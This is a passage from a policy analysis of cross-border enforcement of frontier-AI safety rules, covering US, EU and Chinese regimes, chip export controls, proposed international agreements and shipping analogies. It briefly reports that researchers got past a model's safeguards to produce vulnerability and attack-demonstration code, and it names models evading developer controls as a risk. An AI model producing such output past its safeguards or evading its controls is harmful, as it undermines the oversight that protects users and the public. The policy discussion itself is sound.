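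The November plan goes well beyond what a market-access rule can do by itself. If Lintang trained a model and used it only to design the next one, Germany would have no sale to forbid, but Singapore could order the company to stop.

### The Anthropic bill and the OpenAI blueprint

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework alongside the June essay. Its scope clause covers any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The clause has no headquarters test, so if most of Lintang's €2 billion turnover came from AI, Lintang would meet the definition just as an American company would.

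Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government and doesn't explain how an American agency would supervise a company in Singapore. The agency could presumably cut off Lintang's sales in Illinois. It would have much more trouble checking whether Lintang secures its model weights the way its safety framework describes.

In October, Anthropic turned these ideas into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a high bar for stopping a model: a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other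 agency could suspend it.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting among those affected. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas.

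OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. If it missed a deadline, as it might in a busy month, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing.

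OpenAI's scope clause refers to "the most capable frontier models" but gives no figures, leaving policymakers to set the threshold. The clearest consequence for foreign companies comes from a separate rule on government purchasing, which would bar federal agencies from running frontier systems on their own devices unless the systems had gone through a recognised safety evaluation.

| Proposal (2026) | Developers it would bind | What the authorities could stop |
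|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Developers of the most capable models; no figures | Nothing, apart from use on federal systems |
| Amodei, June | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Releases, for four named risks |
| Anthropic framework, June | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus a revenue or spending test | New releases; in extreme cases, use of existing models |
| Amodei, September | All frontier companies for evaluators; companies in democracies for common standards | Left to later agreement |
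| Anthropic draft bill, October | Developers of the most powerful models | Release or use, through a federal judge |
| Amodei, November | Companies at or near the frontier | Training, internal use and release |

Most of these texts use neutral wording. The exception is Amodei's second step in September, which depends on whether a developer's country is a democracy and so leaves out the Chinese companies until the third step. But neutral wording does little to widen coverage here. A US statute could define a frontier developer without mentioning America and still place evaluators only in American offices.

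### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has shown that a home state can act quickly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

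The letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations count as a foreign national anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as any company incorporated abroad. A German engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa could therefore lose access while American colleagues kept it.

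In practice, the American user lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. How serious this was remains disputed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tried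 could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, the order withdrew an American model worldwide while the same capability remained available in a Chinese model that Washington couldn't switch off.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a particular company to get a licence for a particular export, without public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Fable's users receive answers to their questions, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review argues that this resembles cloud computing, which the department had treated as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein finds the government's theory at least plausible, since an answer that helped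 someone build a cyber weapon might count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law clearly covered it. A company sued on 23 June.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for testing.

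One letter removed a model from the market worldwide within hours. The European Commission's process of requests and fines would have taken much longer. For anyone who worries that a regulator will be too slow to stop a dangerous release, this is strong evidence for relying on the home state.

The order was, however, a poor model for a safety floor. The letter contained no standard that Anthropic or anyone else could have met in advance, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose the same controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, says the government did ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, and describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. Anthropic's October bill would have sent such a dispute to a judge, who would probably have asked how the Amazon technique could cause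 $1 billion in damage.

Dividing people by nationality was also odd. *The Anthropic episode*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that the order did nothing about an American cybercriminal but shut out a French or British expert defending a power grid. It suggests that the line came from the wording of the export statute rather than from any strategy. That seems likely, but a government that uses whatever statute is available will get rules shaped by that statute's original purpose. American export law separates Americans from foreigners, so an emergency order under it will do the same, whatever the danger.

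### China's rules for public services

China has had binding rules for several years. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which includes the main chatbots. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out how to check training data and test the model's answers, with a lot of attention to political content, discrimination and violations of others' rights.

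The AI Safety Governance Framework, a Chinese guidance document that reached version 3.0 in September 2026, takes a broader view of risk. Its earlier versions already covered the loss of human control and help with biological and chemical weapons, but as guidance they imposed no binding duties of their own.

China's government has at least as much power over its developers as the US government has over Anthropic. But the Interim Measures mainly protect the public in mainland China. They cover services offered to that public and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it there. A Beijing company that sold a model only to customers in Brazil could stay outside the filing system. In this respect, China's main AI rule is a market-access rule, and it applies mostly to Chinese companies because they dominate the Chinese market.

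Chinese authorities have also reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most capable models. Such a limit would resemble the American order of June. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because the model ran on servers it controlled, but several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Beijing would therefore have to act before publication, and a limit would not affect models that people abroad have already downloaded.

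Neither limit would be a safety floor. A government can keep a strong model from foreigners to preserve its advantage and still use the model at home without testing it for loss of control.

### Different floors and changing governments

Equal coverage would require the American and Chinese governments to impose roughly the same requirements. At present, a Chinese company can prepare carefully for its security assessment without measuring whether its model helps with nerve agents. An American company might test for that, but no official has to review its model's political content. Even if both governments required tests for biological weapons, they could set different pass marks.

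Each government also wants its own companies to win. Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time for safety without giving up the American lead, which suggests that support for a strict floor might fade quickly if the lead shrank. His answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. This is a respectable argument for an American floor in late 2026, but it depends on a lead that the United States could lose.

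*Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a Fudan University paper by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argues that mandatory testing would favour Anthropic, which already pays for such tests, and would burden startups and university researchers. Anthropic's framework avoids much of this problem, because few startups and no ordinary university would meet its revenue and spending thresholds. The paper's point about borders is harder to dismiss. Amodei's June essay proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons but not their use abroad. A home state's laws often protect its own residents first, and a safety floor could do the same.

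A government can also drop its floor. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that in 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, then turned towards oversight of frontier models less than three months later. Its policy could as easily have moved away from oversight, as it did in May 2025, when the Trump administration rescinded a Biden administration rule that put model weights under export control. President Trump has since dismissed calls to slow AI down as coming from "negative forces", while Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. An election could move American policy a long way in either direction.

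Market rules can change too, as the EU's have. If the EU weakened its rules, California's would still apply to the American companies. But if the federal government and the states abandoned theirs, no other government could send inspectors into an American lab.

Other countries would have little say in this. After the June order, a European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported. European politicians called for more investment in European technology, according to Euronews (2026). None of them could appeal to the Commerce Department. Being allies evidently gave European governments little influence. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that several of them had just joined an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, even as Washington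 restricted their access to frontier models.

Amodei's coalition of democracies might give some of these countries a voice. Its members would coordinate their safety rules and gradually admit other states that met the coalition's standards. Each member would still keep full authority over its own affairs, so the others could object to a change in American policy but not prevent it.

The aviation comparison here counts against the home-state view. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Both had relied on American certification for years but had kept the power to ground aircraft themselves. A country that left frontier AI entirely to American or Chinese regulators would have no such fallback, and a home regulator that works closely with a national champion may be slow to admit a mistake.

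Finally, the plan relies on frontier developers staying in countries that want to regulate them. Singapore would have to build a testing agency just to supervise Lintang, and it might prefer a light rule that attracted more developers. If it did regulate strictly, the founders could move to Dubai. Amodei would deal with reluctant states by putting those outside his coalition at a disadvantage. Its members would share advanced chips with one another and withhold them from adversaries.

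## The case for tying the floor to chips and cloud computing

Lintang could move its headquarters to Dubai and give up its German customers, but it can't train a frontier model without thousands of advanced chips, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips that developers use for training. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government that controls any of these steps could reserve the chips for developers that meet the safety floor. That would let the government enforce the floor even against companies that sell nothing abroad and whose own governments don't want to regulate them.

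Chips are also convenient to regulate. A large cluster can use as much electricity as a town, so it is hard to hide, and an inspector can count the chips and estimate how large a model they could train. A condition on chips applies before training, when the developer can still change how it builds the model. Chips also age quickly, so a developer that breaks the terms will need new ones within a few years.

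The US government has most of this power and already uses it, though for a different purpose.

### How American law follows a chip abroad

Suppose a company in London designs an AI chip, pays TSMC to make it in Taiwan and sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. The chip never enters the United States, but the sale can still need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The law works in four steps:

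1. The foreign direct product rule brings the chip under American law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, this happens if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so nearly all advanced AI chips qualify.
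2. The seller checks whether this particular sale needs a licence. That depends on the type of chip, the destination, the buyer and the use.
3. If it does, the Bureau can attach conditions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, a licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and the seller must tell the buyer which conditions apply to it.
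4. The obligations stay with the chip after delivery. They apply "in perpetuity", as Robson (2025), in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, puts it, and can reach a foreign data centre that merely houses a tenant's servers.

The origin of a product is not a recognised ground for jurisdiction, and American allies have objected to rules based on it before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to equip a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Communities protested that goods have no nationality, and Washington lifted the sanctions within months. Chip companies have still mostly complied with the newer rules, presumably because they depend on American suppliers.

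### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies, even those outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement still applied. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and that data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies.

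The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this practice from 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

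"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running all year at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would perform a little under 10²⁵ operations, roughly the threshold for Anthropic's proposed framework. If several data centres share work as a single system, their capacity counts together.

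The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a centre that starts renting to a Chinese company next year may need a licence for hardware it bought two years ago, even if it had no part in the original sale. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

This requires data centres to know a lot about their customers. The Bureau expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers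 a customer that rents chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. A data centre may therefore need to know who its customers' customers are, but existing contracts may not entitle it to ask, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

Lintang is a restricted company because its ultimate parent is in Beijing. If Lintang was already renting more than about 750 chips in Malaysia when the rule took effect, the data centre has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". American officials still can't switch off the chips, but they can stop the data centre from buying the next generation, which may be nearly as bad for its business.

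Like the June order against Fable 5, the rule has an uncertain legal basis, and for much the same reason. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bill to extend export controls to remote access, which the Bureau had urged Congress to pass, has still not become law. The Bureau now argues that the 2023 rule already prohibited much of this remote access. Data centres that relied on its earlier advice about cloud computing will probably dispute that, and a court could side with them.

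### How much depends on headquarters

American law now covers advanced chips regardless of who buys them. The November 2024 text of the foreign direct product rule covered them only if they were going to listed countries or to companies headquartered in some of those countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, extended the coverage to all destinations. The Trump administration has now formally rescinded most of that rule but kept the worldwide coverage, as Morrison Foerster notes.

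However, whether a sale needs a licence still depends heavily on headquarters. If Lintang's founders bought out their Beijing parent, the Malaysian data centre could rent them 10,000 of its existing chips without triggering the new restriction, even though the model and engineers would be the same. New chips for Malaysia would usually need a licence anyway, because the Bureau considers Malaysia one of five countries from which chips are likely to reach prohibited users. But recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports.

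Headquarters tests produce some odd results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, allows case-by-case review of applications to ship H200-class chips to China, but applications to supply Chinese-owned companies elsewhere face a presumption of denial. Lintang's parent could therefore have a better chance of getting the chips in Beijing than Lintang would in Singapore. Chip designers face a headquarters test too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that Israeli designers can't qualify for one of the two approved categories because of where they are headquartered.

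So the controls with the longest reach fail the tests of neutral wording and equal coverage, and they do so deliberately. The November rule is meant to undermine the ability of companies headquartered in "countries of concern" to train advanced models. A Chinese developer would still be a target of the rule even if it passed every safety test.

Anthropic sorts its customers in a similar way. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it doesn't serve, including China. Anthropic would refuse Lintang even if Lintang wanted Claude only to answer staff questions about holiday pay. Anthropic's test may also cover companies that the government's test doesn't. If three Chinese companies each owned 20 percent of Lintang, it might have no ultimate parent in China but would still be 60 percent Chinese-owned.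 Anthropic worried about Chinese companies' legal obligations to their government and that they would use its models to improve their own. Those may be good reasons for a ban, but a customer can't resolve these concerns by making its own models safer.

### Turning chip access into a safety condition

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to linking chips with safety. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) says the rule was meant to give access to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". Data centres could qualify for special authorisations by meeting conditions on access and security. But the rule divided the world into tiers, with 18 countries in the most favoured one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, so developers would not all have had access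 on equal terms. The government never enforced the rule.

A condition that was open to everyone would need changes to several tools:

| Tool | What exists in late 2026 | What a safety floor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Conditions on customers, site security and chip performance | A condition that the developer meets the floor |
| Cloud providers' checks | Checks on who owns the customer | Checks on whether the customer's models meet the floor |
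| Chips that report location | Optional software | Required reports from all large clusters |
| Chips that report workload | Research proposals | A tested system and inspectors whom both sides trust |

Export licences can already carry detailed terms. To sell H200-class chips to China under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January policy, an exporter must certify that shipments there will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who wants to use the chips remotely, including for training, and an independent laboratory must test the chips' speed in the United States before they are exported. The policy does not require anyone to test what the buyer's models can do.

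The November rule contains a more useful template. It exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if someone files the arrangement with the Bureau. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent many chips for a purpose the government considers harmless. A second exemption could cover developers that file evidence of meeting the safety floor. It would be fairly easy to draft, but Washington would have to accept that a Chinese company could earn the right to train a frontier model on American technology.

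Export rules also don't cover domestic training. A California company that trains its models in Texas needs no export licence for its chips, so a condition in those rules would bind its foreign competitors but not the company itself. Congress would have to impose the same requirement on domestic training. Otherwise, Chinese and European developers could fairly call the floor a trade barrier.

Cloud providers could do much of the checking, since they know who rents the chips and roughly how many. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration did not finalize the proposal before leaving office. It would have covered only foreign customers and required reports rather than safety tests, but it would have told the government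 about a training run early enough to ask questions. Host countries can collect information too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported, and a duty like that can apply regardless of who owns the tenant.

Chips that report their location are technically feasible. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within three milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre operators see where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025,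 proposed making location checks a condition of export. A smuggler could keep a chip offline, but the authorities would know from the missing replies which buyer to visit.

Reporting what a chip is doing is much harder. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and an inspector could repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. This could show how much computing power went into a model and whether the developer had hidden a training run. It would not show whether the model gives useful help with nerve agents, so someone would still have to test it.

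Even if all of this worked, a president could trade away a safety condition, because governments use export controls in trade bargaining. In November 2025 the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year. The rule had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

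### Chinese chips, smuggling and cheaper training

The position also assumes that developers can't get enough computing power elsewhere. For now, the American controls are clearly hurting Chinese developers. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, told AFP that the new rule and American efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying models through their outputs amount to a short-term "total lockdown" (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). Chinese companies already ran models on domestic chips, but most had preferred Nvidia's for training.

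That is changing. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Supply has been the main limit. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Nvidia sells far more than that, but training a frontier model takes only part of Nvidia's output.

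Washington also claims some authority over Huawei's chips. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that using them "risks violating" American export rules, Mondaq reports. The warning may deter a data centre in Malaysia that also wants to buy from Nvidia, but it can do little to deter one in Inner Mongolia.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The estimate is very uncertain, but even 10,000 chips is 13 times the threshold in the November rule. Location checks would help, but not with chips already in China that lack the feature.

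The most serious problem in the long run may be that developers need less and less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months over the previous decade, and progress has probably been faster since. Even at the older pace, if a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a developer could train its equal in the same time with 12,500 chips two years from now, and with fewer than 750 less than five years from now.

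Supporters of chip controls can answer that the best models will still need the most chips, so controls would continue to apply to the frontier as it advances. That is a good answer for dangers that appear only in the newest models, but a weaker one for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone build one doesn't become safer when better models appear. Against that danger, chip controls would give people a few years to prepare other defences.

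Refusing to sell chips to Chinese companies also speeds up their search for substitutes. Chen told AFP that the restrictions have made these companies more determined to switch to domestic chips, and another Chinese analyst predicted that the shift would become "irreversible". A safety condition that Chinese developers could meet would give them less reason to switch than a flat refusal does. But they will value American chips less the longer Washington waits to offer one.

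## The case for an agreement among states

A Chinese developer has little reason to rely on a safety condition that Washington wrote and might give up in the next trade dispute. It could more easily rely on one that Beijing had helped write and enforced at home. If every government with a frontier developer agreed to enforce the same floor, a company couldn't escape it by moving its headquarters or selling only at home, and the officials enforcing it could enter the company's offices.

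It would be difficult to get governments to join, especially those that hope to attract developers with light rules. Supporters answer that members can put states that stay out at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, an agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with states outside it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Companies may also support an agreement, because those that face strict rules at home usually want foreign competitors to face them too.

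### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe how such an agreement could work for frontier models:

1. A new body, the International AI Organization, develops minimum standards with national regulators. In the paper's example, every state would have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations (a tenth of the figure in Anthropic's later framework), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
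2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and supervises the developers on its territory. A small state can ask the organisation to do the technical monitoring, but it still has to punish breaches itself.
3. The organisation reviews the state's laws and its ability to enforce them. If both are good enough, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states admit only AI products whose whole supply chain lies in certified states. They can also refuse to export chips and other important inputs to everyone else.

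Suppose the organisation has certified Singapore and Germany but not Malaysia. Lintang can't sell its model to German customers, because it trained the model in Malaysia. The Malaysian data centre also struggles to buy new chips. Either Malaysia adopts the standards or Lintang trains its next model somewhere else. If the founders move the company to Dubai, the United Arab Emirates needs a certificate too, so the move gains them nothing unless they can do without foreign customers and chips.

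International agreements are often hard to enforce because a member that punishes an outsider loses some trade, so each member would rather leave the job to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying from uncertified states would risk losing its own certificate. They admit that this stricter version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few key markets left.

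Some evidence suggests that pressure of this kind changes laws. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, assesses countries' anti-money-laundering rules and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. They also caution that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much it has fallen.

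The import ban looks like the weakest part. It would extend to goods that a company developed with the help of AI from an uncertified state. That may have seemed manageable in 2023, but a German shop importing Malaysian chairs would now have to find out whether the designer had used a chatbot, and which one, and customs officers couldn't check this by inspecting the chairs. A ban on selling the AI service itself would be much easier to enforce, though it would put less pressure on governments. World trade law might also be an obstacle, because its exceptions for safety and security usually concern a finished product and only arguably cover the way a company made it.

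Certifying states also means that a careful developer in an uncertified state loses its customers just as a careless one does, and it can't fix this by improving its model. Under the EU AI Act, Lintang can at least comply on its own. Until nearly all the relevant states joined, a developer's location would therefore matter more under this scheme than under the EU's market rule.

All this assumes that the United States and China would take part. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. A government might use an international inspectorate to learn a rival's technical secrets, so the scheme leaves inspections to national regulators. The scheme could also reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for the states most advanced in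 nuclear technology.

But keeping foreign inspectors out also makes cheating easier. The United States and China would each have to trust the other's regulator to fail domestic models when it should. Unless technical methods of verification can replace some of that trust, each side might prefer no agreement to one it suspects the other of breaking. The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, so a state could comply fully and still train a dangerous model in a military data centre.

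A narrower variant relies on chips alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international agency hadn't found compliant. This avoids the problem with the chairs, and it would turn the existing American controls into a condition that a state could meet by regulating well. The agreement would become less effective as developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

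### Altman's forum

Sam Altman's proposal for an American-led forum relies on a different incentive, access to AI technology. He raised it at a lunch for government leaders and AI executives during the G7 summit in France in June 2026, and set it out two weeks later in the *Financial Times*. The forum would set standards, provide expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

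Trager and colleagues would get their leverage from the trade laws of many states, while Altman would get much of his from American models, which the US government and a few companies can withhold. His approach could be much quicker to set up, because it doesn't require dozens of parliaments to pass import rules. The timing probably helped too, since Washington had cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than a week before the lunch. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that common standards could be a path to "ongoing and continued access" to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

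However, access to American models is worth most to countries that have no frontier developer. Kenya might accept demanding rules in return for reliable access, but it has no frontier lab for those rules to bind. China has strong models of its own and would give up less by refusing. Lehane also spoke of a forum for "democratic countries", which would exclude China and might complicate Singapore's membership.

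It is also unclear who would discipline the American companies. Altman writes that the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", but the other members can't punish OpenAI by withholding its own models. They could close their markets to it or rely on Washington. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents a US federal law as a strong foundation for the international effort. The forum would then spread an American floor to other countries. Without a federal law, its members would be following standards that the leading developers could ignore at home.

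The companies' role in the forum is also disputed. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the executives' offer if governments and civil society help set the standards and the results can be enforced. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected when Amodei asked for looser antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez said a few Silicon Valley firms shouldn't set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them". A smaller company could reasonably have the same worry about Altman's forum.

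### How ports enforce safety rules on foreign ships

Shipping has dealt with a version of the headquarters problem for decades. A Greek owner can register a ship in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, where more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage is registered. The country of registration, called the flag state, must ensure that the ship meets international safety rules. Some flag states have competed for business by making few checks. An owner can switch flags with some paperwork, whereas moving Lintang to Dubai would be a major undertaking.

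The shipping rules come from conventions negotiated at the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency. SOLAS, for example, covers safety, including fire protection and lifeboats, and MARPOL covers pollution. The agency audits its member states but can't punish anyone. Enforcement happens in port, where local inspectors may board a foreign ship, check its certificates and look more closely if something seems wrong. If they find the ship dangerous, they can detain it until the owner makes repairs.

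An owner can't get around this by choosing a flag state that hasn't joined the conventions, because the ship will still face the rules in every port that applies them. MARPOL requires its members to apply its requirements to ships from non-member states as far as necessary to give those ships "no more favourable treatment", and a 1978 protocol to SOLAS contains a similar clause.

Ports in a region also work together. Maritime authorities in Europe and Canada have shared inspection results under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding since 1982. They carry out about 17,000 inspections a year, and in recent years they have found at least one defect in roughly half and detained the ship in about 4 percent, or nearly 700 a year. Authorities under the Tokyo Memorandum, which covers Asia and the Pacific, carry out about 30,000 inspections a year and detain ships at a broadly similar rate.

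Under the Paris system, a high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, and a low-risk ship every two or three years. The risk rating depends partly on the flag state's record, along with the ship's age, type and history, so an owner who picks a flag state with a poor record can expect more inspections. Ports throughout the region can also refuse entry to a ship that has been detained repeatedly.

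This is arguably a better model for AI than certifying states. A sound ship from a flag state with a poor record can still pass inspection and unload. Under the same approach, European officials could test Lintang's model whether or not Singapore had joined an agreement, and they would test more often if Singapore's regulator had a poor record. Lintang would face some delay because of where it was based, but it could still enter the market by passing the tests. The participating states would have to share results, as members of a pooled market would, so that a developer couldn't take a model rejected in one country to another.

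The comparison fails because inspectors can't detain a model as they can a ship. A ship has to enter the port to deliver its cargo, and detaining it there prevents it from sinking elsewhere. If Germany bars Lintang's model, the model keeps running in Malaysia, and an inspector in Germany couldn't see how well the Malaysian data centre protects the weights.

Ship inspectors also know fairly well what to look for. The first SOLAS convention followed the sinking of the Titanic, and later versions drew on many more accidents. An inspector can test a fire pump in minutes. Nobody has a comparable checklist for the risk of losing control of an AI model, and a model may behave differently once people use it in ways the testers didn't anticipate.

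Even in shipping, some owners avoid inspection. Hundreds of old tankers now carry oil from countries under sanctions, many with doubtful insurance and some under false flags. They avoid strict ports and sail to ones that accept the cargo. A developer in a country outside the agreement could avoid inspection in much the same way by serving only domestic customers.

### Aviation ratings

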